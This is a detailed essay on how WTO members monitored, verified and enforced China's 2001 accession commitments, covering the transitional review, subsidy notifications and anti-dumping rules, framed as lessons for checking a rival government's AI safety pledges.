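# What monitoring China's WTO commitments teaches about monitoring a rival's AI safety pledges

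## What China promised in 2001 and who was to check

The United States and China have begun to make each other pledges about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for telling each other of serious AI incidents. With any such pledge, each government must find out whether its rival is keeping its word and decide what to do if it is not. Governments have long faced the same problem in trade. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001 on unusually detailed terms. Its partners have since tried to hold it to those terms by reading its reports, questioning its officials, suing it and putting duties on its goods. The United States is also a member, and China monitors and sues it in turn. Trade rules differ from AI safety pledges in many ways, so any lessons for AI drawn from the trade record are inferences.

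The WTO is an organisation of governments that began work on 1 January 1995, succeeding the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. All members accept common rules, such as the duty to publish trade laws. Each also commits to its own ceilings on tariffs (taxes on imports) and its own list of service industries it will open to foreigners, and it must give every other member the best terms it gives to any. A member that thinks another has broken its obligations can take the case to a WTO tribunal, called a panel, and then to the Appellate Body, an appeal court that has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

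### The price of entry

Article XII of the WTO's founding treaty lets a government join "on terms to be agreed" and sets no limit on what existing members may ask. China's terms took fifteen years to settle. The Republic of China had been a founding party to GATT, but its government withdrew in 1950 after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan. The People's Republic applied in 1986 to resume the seat. Talks stalled after the crackdown on protesters in June 1989, restarted in 1992, and were still unfinished when the WTO began operating.

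The delay meant that China had to promise more to get in. *WTO Reform and China*, by the legal scholar Henry Gao (2021), says that Western governments had at first wanted to hold China up as an example to the communist bloc. By the mid-1990s the Cold War was over, the former Soviet countries were queuing to join on whatever terms China got, and Chinese goods had begun to alarm producers in many home markets. Gao describes a tariff cut from 43 percent before accession to 10 percent by 2005, and the opening of more than 100 of 160 service sectors. Much of the tariff cut came before China joined. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported in *World Trade Organization* (2002) that China's average tariff was already about 17 percent in 1999 and about 14 percent on entry.

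China also accepted reduced rights. For twelve years, other members could restrict a surge of imports from China alone, with less proof of harm than the ordinary rules require. The United States did so only once, on tyres. Members could also treat China as a non-market economy when they calculated duties on its underpriced exports. China and other members later disagreed about what the expiry of that clause meant.

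China's exporters already faced ordinary tariff rates in most markets under bilateral treaties, so Henry Gao thinks the usual emphasis on lower foreign tariffs exaggerates what China gained in return for its promises. He thinks the main direct benefits were access to the WTO's tribunals and a role in writing its rules, and that integration into global supply chains was a larger, indirect benefit.

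### Which sentences bind

China's accession commitments, the promises it made in order to join the WTO, are in two main documents. The first is the Accession Protocol, which the WTO published with its decision to admit China in *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). Its main text is only eleven pages, followed by long annexes of products, services and dates. The second, the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001), records the negotiations in 343 numbered paragraphs, in which members state their worries and "the representative of China" answers them.

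Most of the paragraphs in the Working Party's report are not binding. Section 1.2 of the Protocol gives treaty force only to those listed in paragraph 342 of the report, a little over 140 of them. These end with words to the effect that the Working Party "took note" of the commitment. The list leaves out paragraph 43, in which the Chinese representative stated that state-owned banks lent to state-owned enterprises "exclusively under market conditions". It includes paragraph 46, in which he confirmed that state firms would buy and sell on commercial considerations alone and that the government would not influence their commercial decisions, directly or indirectly, except as WTO rules allow. Another member can therefore sue over the commitments in paragraph 46.

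The choice of which paragraphs would bind sometimes worked against China. In paragraph 18, which is binding, China promised without qualification to treat Chinese and foreign enterprises the same. The Chinese representative's caveats to that promise are in paragraph 17, which is not binding. The law professor Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, thinks the Chinese government probably never intended to promise so much.

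GAO auditors counted 685 commitments on how China would run its trade regime in the package of more than 800 pages, in addition to tariff commitments on more than 7,000 products. The commitments vary widely in how specific they are. China must issue certain import licences within three working days of approving a quota, or ten at most, while 123 of the commitments only confirm that China will obey WTO agreements that already applied to it. An outsider can check the three-day rule by counting days, but checking a general promise to conform means first settling what conformity requires in each case.

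### Promises that no other member made

Many of China's commitments are what trade lawyers call WTO-plus obligations, which go beyond what the general agreements require of every member. Earlier new members had accepted a few. Qin finds China's in seven areas, including transparency, judicial review, foreign investment and the running of the economy.

China must translate all its trade laws, regulations and other measures, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of putting them into force. No other member has to do this under WTO rules. China also may not make approval of foreign investments depend on the transfer of technology, on research done in China or on the absence of a competing Chinese supplier. The WTO had no general agreement on investment, so this obligation was new to the system. China must also keep out of the commercial decisions of its state firms,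 including those that do no foreign trade, whereas the ordinary WTO rule covers only firms with special trading privileges.

Anyone can see whether a translation has appeared, but perhaps only the people in the conversation know whether an official hinted at a technology transfer before granting an approval, or telephoned a state steelmaker about its ore supplier. The translation promise was the most visible of the three, but also among the least realistic. More than twenty national bodies and all the provinces issue hundreds of new measures each year, and Qin judged that the transparency terms included some that China was "almost certain to breach". The American government reported in December 2002 that the translations were running late. A promise of that sort produces a violation in the first year, from which the monitor learns very little about the other side's good faith.

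Qin's larger objection is that members wrote special rules for China without stating why. She infers the reasons from China's size, fear of competition from its producers and demand for access to its market. She thinks the promises about prices and state firms were clearly needed, since WTO rules assume market economies and China was leaving a planned one. She finds the demands on transparency and courts harder to justify, because many other developing countries had the same weaknesses.

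### What each side hoped for

American law then required a yearly review of China's ordinary tariff treatment, while WTO members must grant one another such treatment without conditions. President Bill Clinton therefore asked Congress in 2000 to make that treatment permanent. The House agreed in May by 237 votes to 197, and the Senate in September by 83 to 15.

The case for the vote began with commerce. In an April 1999 paper, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) presented China's entry as an opportunity to address unfair trade practices, discriminatory regulation and a lack of transparency. Clinton called the deal "a one-way street" because China opened its market while the United States merely kept its own as open as before. Supporters then made many other claims, according to *China's Entry into the WTO* (2023), a chapter in the twenty-year assessment *China and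 the WTO*. Clinton's officials said that entry would strengthen reformers in Beijing. Joe Biden, then a senator, expected it to help keep the peace across the Taiwan Strait. Charlene Barshefsky, who headed USTR, saw "no reason to expect any substantial increases in Chinese imports at all". Imports from China rose from 1.0 percent of American GDP in 2000 to 2.6 percent in 2010.

Critics pointed to China's human rights record, its threats to Taiwan, its part in nuclear proliferation, its labour abuses and its environmental standards. The administration answered doubts about compliance by saying that more than 130 other WTO members would be watching and that the United States would not be alone in enforcing the terms.

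In February 2002 President Jiang Zemin told a seminar of provincial governors and ministers that Washington had let China into the WTO to bring about political liberalisation through economic liberalisation, not out of "a sudden act of kindness". He said China had to keep a clear head and pursue its own strategic intentions, which were to attract foreign investment, strengthen its industries, help make international rules, and discipline the state's own economic management. Jiang spoke of using WTO rules to "constrain China's policy and govern the government", according to *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO* (2023), another chapter in the same assessment. He had also laid down the principles that China should join as a developing country and with a balance of rights and obligations. Henry Gao concludes that the final terms failed to meet most of Jiang's principles.

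So Clinton and Jiang agreed about what the Americans were hoping for, and Jiang told his officials to prevent it. The accession documents include none of those political hopes. They contain nothing about human rights, Taiwan or nuclear proliferation, and they do not oblige China to privatise anything. They do contain a promise to let market forces set prices in every sector apart from a list of exceptions, together with the promises about state firms. The main dispute is whether these add up to a promise to become a market economy. In its 2017 report to Congress, USTR called it an error to have supported China's entry on terms that proved "ineffective in securing China's embrace of an open, market-oriented trade regime". According to *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO*, China passed the test of implementing its commitments "with flying colors", and Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO,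 gave it an A+ in 2011.

The two verdicts are partly about different things, and the Chinese one is easier to defend on tariffs than on the conduct of the state. Some American complaints rest on written promises rather than disappointed hopes. *China's Entry into the WTO* proposed a joint lawsuit with ten claims, most of them about written commitments, such as those on technology transfer, export taxes and independent courts. Only the tenth relies on what members could reasonably have expected China's economy to become.

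### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The trade record makes little sense unless we distinguish monitoring, verification and enforcement, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means following what a party does by any means, including its own reports. Verification means using evidence the party does not control to establish whether it keeps a promise. Enforcement means penalizing a breach or obtaining a remedy.

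China promised, for example, to cut its tariff on cars from between 80 and 100 percent to 25 percent by 2006. A foreign government monitors this promise by reading the tariff schedule that China publishes. It verifies the promise by asking a carmaker what Chinese customs charged on its last shipment, because the carmaker has a receipt that Beijing does not control. If the receipt showed 40 percent, the government would be enforcing the promise if it then won a WTO case and China either cut the duty or was penalized for keeping it.

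Inspecting imported steel doesn't reveal whether a Chinese city sold the mill cheap land or a bank lent to it below the market rate. The papers that would reveal the subsidy stay in China with the city, the bank and the mill. The negotiators partly foresaw this problem. Section 10 of the WTO protocol requires China to report its subsidies product by product, and section 15 lets a government that runs into "special difficulties" in measuring a Chinese subsidy use prices outside China for comparison. Section 15 helps governments work out the size of a known subsidy, but it doesn't help them find one that China has not reported.

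Most of the checking machinery consists of monitoring, and much of it runs on what China says about itself:

- Notifications are reports that a member files with the WTO about its own measures. China owes them on subsidies, import licences, price controls and much else.
- Committees of delegates from the member governments receive these reports and ask questions about them.
- A special review put China before those committees nine times in its first ten years.
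- The periodic trade policy review covers every member. When China joined, the four largest traders faced one every two years and most others every four or six. Its purpose is understanding, and its rules say that members should not use it as a basis for enforcement.
- An enquiry point in China must answer questions from any government, company or individual, normally within 30 days.
- National reports come from the members themselves. Congress attached two to its vote of 2000: a yearly USTR report on China's compliance, and another from a new commission on the security side of the relationship.

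The WTO does not send inspectors to China to examine a bank's loan book. Verification depends on whoever has independent evidence, usually foreign companies, which may hesitate to share it because they have customers and licences in China to protect.

Enforcement is left to the WTO's tribunals, which act only when a member brings a case. Any member can do so over any binding commitment, including WTO-plus obligations. Once the member has shown a breach, the panel presumes harm, and China must prove there was none. If China loses and does not comply, the winner can suspend trade concessions it has made to China. According to *China's Entry into the WTO*, many governments appeared reluctant to bring cases, especially in the early years, because they feared retaliation or could not get evidence from an opaque system.

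## The ten-year review by committee

The Transitional Review Mechanism brought China before WTO committees nine times in ten years. China accepted it in Section 18 of the Accession Protocol, and no other member has had to go through such a review. Congress had already named a yearly WTO review of China's compliance as an American negotiating aim, in the same law that made China's ordinary tariff treatment permanent. China was joining with thousands of laws and rules still to change, and its partners wanted to follow the changes each year.

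### What Section 18 asked for

Sixteen bodies reviewed China's commitments: three councils, for goods, services and intellectual property, and thirteen committees on narrower matters such as subsidies, customs valuation and food safety. Each covered the commitments within its remit and reported upward. The General Council, in which all members meet to run the organisation, then held its own review. The reviews took place every year from 2002 to 2009, with a final round in 2011.

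An annex required China to supply detailed import and export statistics each year, along with state-owned enterprises' share of trade, price controls and the reasons for them, and industrial plans at every level of government. China also had to report how many licence applications from service companies it had accepted, rejected or left pending, and to give a "response to specific questions" from the General Council or a lower body.

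The reviewing bodies had little power to act on what they found. The General Council "may make recommendations to China and to other Members", while the lower bodies could only report their results. Section 18 sets no penalty for a bad review, but any member can sue China over the same matter without waiting for a review. The section also omits most of the working rules. China had to send its papers to the General Council 30 days ahead, but to the other bodies only "in advance". No rule specifies whether answers must be in writing or what a report should contain. The WTO settles such points by consensus, so any member, including China, can block a decision.

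### The first two reviews

Stewart (2004) used committee minutes to trace the first two rounds of the review in *China's Compliance with World Trade Organization Obligations*, written for the US-China commission that Congress created in 2000. The arguments began within months of accession. In March 2002 American delegates raised insurance and express delivery in the services council. The Chinese delegates replied that the questions were too complex to answer immediately, that they belonged in the annual review, and that nothing said that day should count towards it.

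The United States then proposed a timetable under which China would send its information 90 days before each meeting, other members would send questions 60 days before, and China would answer 30 days before. China refused, arguing that Section 18 contained no such deadlines and that adding them would increase its obligations. By the middle of the year, members had agreed only that each body would hold the review at its last regular meeting of 2002.

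China sent nearly everything on the list, but its papers reached the committees an average of three days before the meetings. At the goods council, the American delegate said he did not have all his experts there to read a document that had only just arrived. Much of the content was description or reassurance. For instance, China had promised to stop limiting which models carmakers could build, and it wrote that it would lift the limits on time.

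China had promised to admit set volumes of certain farm goods at low duty. Its own figures showed that importers had applied for far more than these quotas allowed, yet only 5.9 percent of the wheat quota and 0.1 percent of the maize quota had come in by the end of July 2002. When Australia asked why, the Chinese delegate answered that applicants had asked for too much in the first year and that China could guarantee the allocation of quotas but not their use. On cars, China reported that importers had filled $4.8 billion of the year's quota by August, whereas Japan estimated that only $1.3 billion of cars and parts had entered between April and July. Japan had taken a first step towards verification by comparing its own figure with China's, but the committee had no procedure for deciding which was right.

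The longest dispute was over written answers. The United States, the European Union and Japan wanted written replies before each meeting, which is normal practice in WTO committees. China answered orally at the meeting and argued that Section 18 did not require more. When members complained in September 2002 about the answers on market access, China offered an informal session outside the review. It withdrew the offer after they insisted on keeping the discussion on the formal record. The Chinese delegation did provide the text of its opening statement in some bodies, as the WTO report on the first goods council review shows. Chinese delegates also said that nobody should expect China to "graduate" from an eight-to-ten-year programme in its first year.

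Japan wanted the committees' reports to convey the substance of the discussion, so that the General Council could judge whether to make recommendations. The chairman of the market access committee replied that members would never agree on a summary of what they had said. The committees settled for short factual notes with the minutes attached, and the General Council adopted the package in December without making any recommendations. According to press reports that Stewart quotes, members had not visibly pushed for one because they expected China to reject it. GAO (2003) told Congress that the first round had not met American expectations.

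Expectations were lower for the second round. Only seven members sent papers of questions in 2003, 44 in all, down from thirteen members and 74 papers in 2002. In the import licensing committee, a Chinese delegate went further than before and doubted whether China had to answer questions at all. The American delegate asked what sort of exercise it would be if members could ask questions and China could ignore them, and the point was soon dropped. China's data were again of some use. Its tables showed that it had approved 58 applications from foreign banks in the first period, with 16 pending, and only 7 in the second, with 34 pending.

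Some of the disputed policies changed, but it is hard to give the review much credit. In July 2003 China published draft rules that removed one of the main complaints about farm quotas, after the United States had pressed through several channels and considered a lawsuit. The order of events is clearer for semiconductors. China charged a 17 percent value-added tax on all chips but refunded domestic producers whatever they paid above 3 or 6 percent. Members objected in both reviews, and China kept the refund. The United States filed a formal complaint in March 2004, and by July China had agreed to phase the refund out.

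*Monitor With No Teeth* (2006), a law review article on those two years, argues that a stronger review with official findings might have made the lawsuit unnecessary. It also concedes that China may have planned to hold out as long as it could, because it considered the refund central to building a chip industry.

### One cycle in 2006

By the fifth year the procedure had become routine. The WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Paragraph 18 of the Protocol of Accession* (2006) contains the minutes of the investment measures committee's meeting on 25 October 2006. The United States and the European Union had sent written questions in advance, mainly about China's car and steel policies. China's paper, dated 20 October, reached the European delegation the day before the meeting. The European delegate complained that it largely repeated the previous year's paper and answered none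 of his questions. The Chinese delegate replied that Section 18 set no deadline, so a paper arriving "even five minutes before the meeting" would be legitimate.

An official from Beijing then responded to the questions orally. He said that the car policy, which called for research facilities in new plants, was guidance and not compulsory, and that questions about limits on foreign shareholdings were outside the committee's remit. The European Union had complained about a clause in the steel policy that required foreign investors from outside the industry to show "a high level of public trust", and he pointed out that the line above it required the same of their Chinese counterparts. The European Union had also complained that the same article set higher output thresholds for foreign investors, and the minutes contain no answer to that.

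The European delegate said that parts of the statement were important and asked for it in writing. He added that with a few more days' notice he could have dropped some questions and prepared others. The Chinese delegate promised to consider the request favourably but maintained that China had no duty to grant it. The American delegate was puzzled that China was resisting questions in committee when it had recently answered many of the same ones in private talks with the United States.

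The chairman told members that the review was about transparency and that they could challenge the legality of Chinese rules elsewhere. His report, ready two days later, was a single page with the minutes attached.

The committee's report went to the goods council, which met on 20 November with similar reports from ten other committees. The WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2006) contains the council's minutes. Members took note of the committee reports and then questioned China directly, often repeating questions they had asked in the committees. The European Union wanted a table of China's export restrictions with the quantities, which China had a duty to report. In its paper, China promised the 2006 figures "in a couple of days", though the year was almost over. The United States asked for information about state-owned enterprises. China had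 already told it that the subject was not relevant to a lower committee and now said the same of the council, and the American delegate wondered where it would be relevant.

The last dispute was over whether to attach the minutes to the report. China wanted the report to cite them only by number. The American delegate preferred to attach them, particularly because China had never given written answers. The minutes were the only official text that contained most of what China had said. After a pause for consultations, the chairman undertook to prepare a factual report. The report then went to the General Council, and its published version has the minutes annexed.

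### China's complaint of discrimination

At the November meeting, the European delegate protested that a Chinese delegate had told the market access committee that the review was discriminatory and that China would not cooperate with it. The European delegate asked China to take the remark back. Instead, the Chinese delegate said that his country was used to discrimination and that no other member had to undergo such a review. Cuba supported him and accused unnamed members of a double standard for questioning China while keeping unreported import restrictions of their own.

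China also argued that it had answered every question, and that members asked again because they disliked the answers. When the Americans called some committee reviews unproductive, the Chinese delegate asked where Section 18 defined "productive". The American delegate replied that a review was unproductive when China ignored a question twice. He also named questions that could not have been repeats, such as two about export duties that China had announced only the month before.

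He conceded the central point, acknowledging that only China had to undergo the review and that "one could call that discriminatory". But he argued that China had also enjoyed discrimination in its favour, because members had let it join before its trade laws were in order and had given it years to comply with some of the rules. This is the kind of reason that Qin had found missing from the accession documents, but it weakens with time. By the Americans' own reckoning, China should by then have carried out almost all of its commitments, and many of their complaints in 2006 were about industrial policies that China had adopted since joining. Section 18 did cover these policies, since it called for a review of China's implementation of the WTO agreements as a whole, but China could still fairly say that the review had gone beyond the transition that justified it.

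### What the review was worth

*Monitor With No Teeth* traces the weakness to the consensus rule, which let China veto any report on itself. A report that found a breach could have served as evidence against China in a later lawsuit, so a sensible government would block it. The article concludes that the mechanism was "more of a forum than a review". It leaves open whether that amounts to failure, because the text of Section 18 can also describe a way to gather information. As monitoring, the review worked to a degree, but it added no verification to what members could bring from outside, and it had no means of enforcement.

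Other members, as well as China, contributed to the poor results. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2004) noted that fewer members took part in 2003 and that the United States sent its questions later than the year before, which left China less time to prepare. It recommended earlier American questions and wider participation. Participation did not recover, at least in the goods council. Three parties sent written questions there in 2006, and the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2009) names only two, Japan and the United States.

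Even so, American delegates called the review useful at both 2006 meetings. They said it helped them understand China's trade rules and let them raise concerns in front of other governments, as a supplement to private talks. The review also let the United States hear China's main defence in one dispute before filing suit. In the goods council, the United States asked why China barred foreign firms from importing books and films. China cited the WTO exception for measures that protect public morals, and the American delegate asked why a less restrictive measure would not do. Five months later the United States sued. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The U.S.–China Trade and Economic Relationship* (2011), China relied on public morals again, and the panel ruled against it because a less restrictive alternative existed. The minutes do not prove that the review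 shaped the lawsuit.

### How it ended

The General Council held the final review on 30 November 2011. In *Remarks By United States Ambassador To The World Trade Organization Michael Punke*, Punke (2011) thanked the Chinese officials who had answered questions over the years and praised the "impressive steps" of the first five years. He said that China had since been moving towards state capitalism, and he counted 12 WTO disputes that the United States had brought against it. He also said foreign companies had told their governments that Chinese regulators threatened to withhold approvals from firms that spoke out or helped with a complaint, a problem that affects every other source of evidence.

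Other members were divided, according to *WTO General Council meets just before MC8* (Raja 2011), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. The European Union, Japan, Australia and Mexico listed remaining concerns, while Pakistan said that China had done what it pledged and welcomed the end of the mechanism. The Chinese delegation said it would keep answering members' questions and that people in China agreed on the need to speed up reform.

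The review ended on the date set in 2001, without requiring a decision on whether China was complying. The US-China commission called it a "paper tiger" but also a "somewhat useful" tool for finding facts and drawing attention to disputes. The commission noted that American fact-finding within the WTO would now depend on the regular committees and the periodic trade policy review.

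## Subsidy reports a state writes about itself

After the special review ended in 2011, China still had to report on its own measures to the WTO, like every other member. The United States has complained for about two decades that China's reports on subsidies come late and leave too much out.

### The duty to report

Article 25 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994) requires every member to report each subsidy that it gives to particular enterprises or industries. Members must report a tax break for chipmakers, for example, but not a tax rate that any company can claim. Full reports are due by 30 June of every second year.

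Members answer a standard list of questions about each programme, covering its purpose, the law behind it, its form (such as a grant, loan or tax concession), who receives it and how, and when it starts and ends. They also report the amount per unit of product, or the total budget if they cannot work that out. They should add figures on production, consumption and trade, though each member chooses which ones to supply. With complete answers, a foreign government could roughly estimate how far a subsidy lowers the price of a tonne of steel.

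A member that files nothing faces no penalty. Other members can send it written questions under Article 25.8, and it must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025), many of these questions go unanswered for years or are never answered. The United States proposed fixed deadlines in 2011 and has softened the proposal several times since. Its 2019 version asked members only to try to answer within 60 days, and its 2024 version allowed 90. In October 2023 China, India and Russia were the only members still objecting, but the committee works by consensus, so their objections blocked the proposal.

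Another American-led proposal would have embarrassed late filers by having the chair of the General Council introduce each one as a "Member with notification delay" whenever its ambassador took the floor. Hoekman, Tu and Wolfe predict in *China and WTO Reform* that China and most developing countries will never agree to that wording.

### How many members report

By 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the latest deadline, 73 members had filed their subsidy reports and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share of members that filed, including those that reported having no subsidies, fell from 77 percent for 1995 to 44 percent for 2025. Some of the missing reports arrive late, but many are still missing years later. Steel Market Update (2016), a trade newsletter, listed 89 members that had not filed for 2015 by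 October 2016, 63 that had not filed for 2013 and 57 that had not filed for 2011.

Many governments lack the staff to write these reports, and the WTO's secretariat offers to help officials from poorer members draft theirs. Only nine of the 33 members it invited to a session in November 2026 had said they would come, so staffing may not fully explain the late reports. When more than half the membership is late, a missing report is weak evidence that a government has something to hide.

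Other large traders are a fairer comparison for China, since they have enough officials to prepare the reports. The European Union, the United States and China have all now filed for every year, according to *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026), which turns China's reports into a database. India's record was at one point worse than China's. By 2011 it had filed one report in almost ten years, which named three programmes.

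The American record has gaps too. Xiang and colleagues found that the United States left a larger share of the mandatory questions blank in the 2023 round than any other major economy. Hoekman and colleagues add that it cooperates less than China or the European Union with a separate exercise in which the WTO's secretariat tracks new trade measures. The United States neither answered the questionnaire for that exercise nor checked what the secretariat had found elsewhere.

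### China's reports since 2006

China filed its first subsidy report almost five years after it joined the WTO. The U.S. Department of Commerce and Xiang and colleagues give much the same sequence of events after that. In the table, "local" means any level below the central government.

| Filed | Years covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | Central programmes only |
| 2011 | 2005–2008 | Central programmes only |
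| October 2015 | 2009–2014 | Central programmes only |
| July 2016 | 2001–2014 | First local programmes, a limited selection |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | First report with central and local programmes together |
| July 2019 | 2017–2018 | About 500 programmes, at least two from every province |
| 2021 | 2019–2020 | Central and local programmes |
| July 2023 | 2021–2022 | Central and local programmes |

China has filed for the 2025 round as well, and the subsidies committee was still reviewing that report in October 2026.

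The number of programmes is less certain than the dates. Xiang and colleagues count 85 central programmes in operation in 2001 and 109 in 2014. *20th Anniversary of China's Accession to the WTO*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), reports that China told its 2021 trade policy review it had notified 150 central and 794 local programmes in 2019 and 2021. For the 2023 report, the U.S. Department of Commerce counts "over 150" programmes, whereas Xiang and colleagues find 446 in operation in 2022. They may be counting different things, because a "programme" has no fixed size. The average central programme spends 12.6 billion yuan a year and may combine many separate policies.

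American officials have criticised all these reports. They say that the first three omitted central subsidies for steel, aluminium and fishing, and that many of the local programmes in the 2016 report were ones that the United States had already exposed in lawsuits and China had already ended. The department calls the 2019 report "a minor step forward" but says that the 2023 one dealt mostly with social welfare or with programmes that China had no need to report. WTO records show that the 2023 report did include some industrial support, such as a fund for the hydrogen fuel cell industry in Changshu, a city in Jiangsu province, and another for electric and other new-energy vehicles in nearby Suzhou.

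In 2021 China stated that it had "fully fulfilled" its reporting duties under all WTO agreements. The same year, the secretariat noted that some reports were outstanding, including those on state trading enterprises and farm support. Hoekman and colleagues call the extent of China's compliance "an open question".

Xiang and colleagues, who interviewed the Chinese officials who prepare the reports, attribute the early delays to inexperience and limited capacity. They also reject the complaint about missing detail. Congress often authorises American subsidies one law at a time, which makes individual projects visible, while Beijing channels most support through large central programmes and reports it at that level.

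The first explanation fits the 2006 report better than the 2011 report, because by 2011 China had been a member for almost ten years. The second explanation is stronger, but a foreign steelmaker still cannot tell from a national programme's budget how much of the money reached its competitor.

After 2015, China began to report every two years and to cover its provinces, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to a request from the European Union. Asking through the committee therefore led to some improvement, though it took more than a decade.

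### The American list of 2011

Article 25.10 lets one member report another's unreported subsidies. The member must first raise them with the government concerned, and if that government still doesn't report them, it can take the matter to the subsidies committee. Trade officials call this a counter-notification.

On 6 October 2011 the United States gave the WTO a list of nearly 200 subsidy programmes that China had not reported, together with 50 from India. According to USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011), the Chinese programmes came from a US investigation of China's support for green technology opened a year earlier, three WTO lawsuits, and countervailing duty investigations. In a countervailing duty investigation, the Commerce Department works out how much an import is subsidised so that the United States can charge a duty to offset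 it.

These investigations often rely on companies' financial statements, government gazettes and company records, according to Xiang and colleagues. Much of the American list therefore probably came from documents that Chinese authorities and companies had published or handed over. Washington still needed years of casework and people who could read the sources, and USTR now has a centre with Mandarin-speaking analysts for this work. Few other members that rely on the same reports could do as much.

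China filed its second report before the end of that year, within three months of the American list. It was probably already working on the report when the list arrived, since four years of central programmes take time to write up. The final session of the special review was also held that November. The report stopped at 2008 and, by the American account, still contained no local programmes. China first reported those almost five years after the list.

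### How much the reports leave out

Xiang and colleagues tested China's reports for completeness in two ways. They first searched a Chinese legal database for tax breaks introduced in 2021 and found twelve that China clearly had to report, all of which it had reported. They then collected 3,559 mentions of subsidies from American countervailing duty cases against Chinese firms, dropped the vague ones, and matched about 80 percent of the rest to programmes in the reports. The most common unmatched items were export credits.

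That is a better result than the American complaints would suggest, though the second test has a weakness. A programme that China reported only after an American case had exposed it would seem to count as a match, and the Commerce Department says that the 2016 report included many such programmes. A match also doesn't show that the amount is right. The economists looked for signs that China under-reports in particular industries and found none, but their estimates were imprecise and their industry data ended in 2013. Chips, Washington's most insistent complaint in recent years, became a priority for Chinese subsidies largely after that.

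Xiang and colleagues add up the budgets in the reports and find that direct support from the central government has held steady at about 0.8 percent of GDP since 2008. This figure excludes tax breaks, which make up about 60 percent of the central programmes, because China gives no amounts for them. About a fifth of the yearly budgets for the other programmes are also missing. The reports omit cheap land, shares bought by state funds and state bank loans, though whether the loans count as subsidies is disputed. Agriculture takes 46.6 percent of the reported money, so the total is a poor guide to what Beijing spends on manufacturing.

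In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the total for the directly comparable kinds of Chinese subsidy at 0.9 percent of GDP. It had to estimate amounts that Xiang and colleagues took from China's own budget figures. The two results are close, which suggests that China does not badly understate the total for the kinds of support it reports. The figures for any one industry could still be wrong.

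Using a wider count, the Kiel Institute, a German research centre, put China's industrial subsidies at about 221 billion euros, or 1.73 percent of GDP, in 2024. Xiang and colleagues consider this consistent with their estimate of 0.8 percent, because only about 40 percent of central programmes come with a budget. The argument works only if the average tax break costs the treasury about as much as the average spending programme, which nobody can check from the reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published measurements of industrial spending in 2022 but left China out.

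The U.S. Department of Commerce cites far bigger sums. They include an estimated $750 billion that Beijing first set aside for its Made in China 2025 industrial plan, and a fundraising target of more than $1.8 trillion for nearly 2,000 government investment funds, which had raised about $1 trillion by 2021. These sums can't be compared with annual subsidy spending, because they are spread over many years and funds that buy shares may get their money back. But the sums do show how much support takes a form that China's reports don't cover.

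### When the documents stop

Nearly all the checks on China's reports depend on other information published in China. Xiang and colleagues tested the reports by looking for the original policy documents, which they found for every central programme but only a little more than a third of the local ones. Some of the missing documents may never have been online, and others had been on pages that no longer work. Even the American figures for the investment funds and the industrial plan come from a Chinese data firm and a Chinese financial news site.

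The evidence on subsidies is better than one might fear because a city that wants fuel cell makers to apply for its money, for example, has to tell them about it, though it could do so privately. The U.S. Department of Commerce says that China often runs its subsidies through "normative documents", lower-level official instructions that it rarely notifies to the WTO and sometimes does not publish. China also promised in 2001 to publish all its trade measures in one official journal, but the department finds that the journal lacks most of the measures behind its subsidies.

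China's enquiry point, the office that must answer foreign questions about trade rules, should have been the remedy. In 2020 the United States asked it for certain measures on semiconductors and wild-catch fishing. China refused, and according to the United States it had no valid reason to do so.

Each time a foreign government uses a published Chinese notice in a lawsuit or a duty case, it gives China a reason to publish less. Other governments whose rivals read what they publish have the same incentive. In 2023 the WTO's secretariat turned all members' subsidy reports for 2019 and 2020 into a searchable database, but it soon abandoned the work because some members objected.

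Xiang and colleagues doubt that China gains much by hiding subsidies from the WTO. They argue that the reports were never detailed enough to show duty investigators what a particular company received, and that a large trader risks more embarrassment from being caught omitting a subsidy than from reporting it. But reports that general also do little to help a competitor find out what subsidies its rivals receive, which is a large part of Article 25's purpose.

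Countervailing duty investigations can depend less on China's cooperation than WTO subsidy reports do. The US Commerce Department sends questions to the exporters and the Chinese government, and if they do not cooperate, it may fill the gaps with assumptions that count against them. An exporter that withholds its records can therefore face a higher duty, whereas a government that sends the WTO an incomplete report faces no penalty. By January 2025 the United States had 87 countervailing duty orders in force on Chinese goods. These investigations cover only goods that China exports to the investigating country. China also has good reason to distrust the results, because the investigators work for the government of the industry that competes with its exporters.

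## The market economy clause that each side read its own way

Besides duties on subsidized goods, governments can charge anti-dumping duties when a foreign company sells a product abroad for less than at home and this harms producers in the importing country. Section 15 of China's Accession Protocol sets out how other WTO members may calculate these duties for Chinese goods. Part of it expired on 11 December 2016, and governments have disagreed since about what that changed.

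### How the choice of prices sets the duty

Investigators compare the export price with the "normal value", which is usually the price of the same product in the exporter's country. The difference is the dumping margin, and the duty normally equals it. If a Chinese factory sells a case of bolts for $100 in China and $90 in Europe, the margin is $10, or about 11 percent of the export price.

Now suppose the investigators reject the Chinese price because they believe the state holds down what the factory pays for steel, electricity and loans. They work out what the same bolts would cost to make in a third country with a market economy, add a profit, and arrive at $126. The margin is now $36 and the duty 40 percent, though the factory has done nothing differently. Even a factory that charged $90 in both markets, and so was not dumping by its own prices, would face the 40 percent duty.

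*From 'Non-market Economy' to 'Significant Market Distortions'* (Du, 2022) reports that European margins on Chinese goods average almost twice those on other countries' goods. The European Commission estimated that treating China as a market economy would lower the duties by 30 percent and raise Chinese imports by 18 to 28 percent. These figures do not show that the method is unfair, since China's own prices may be distorted.

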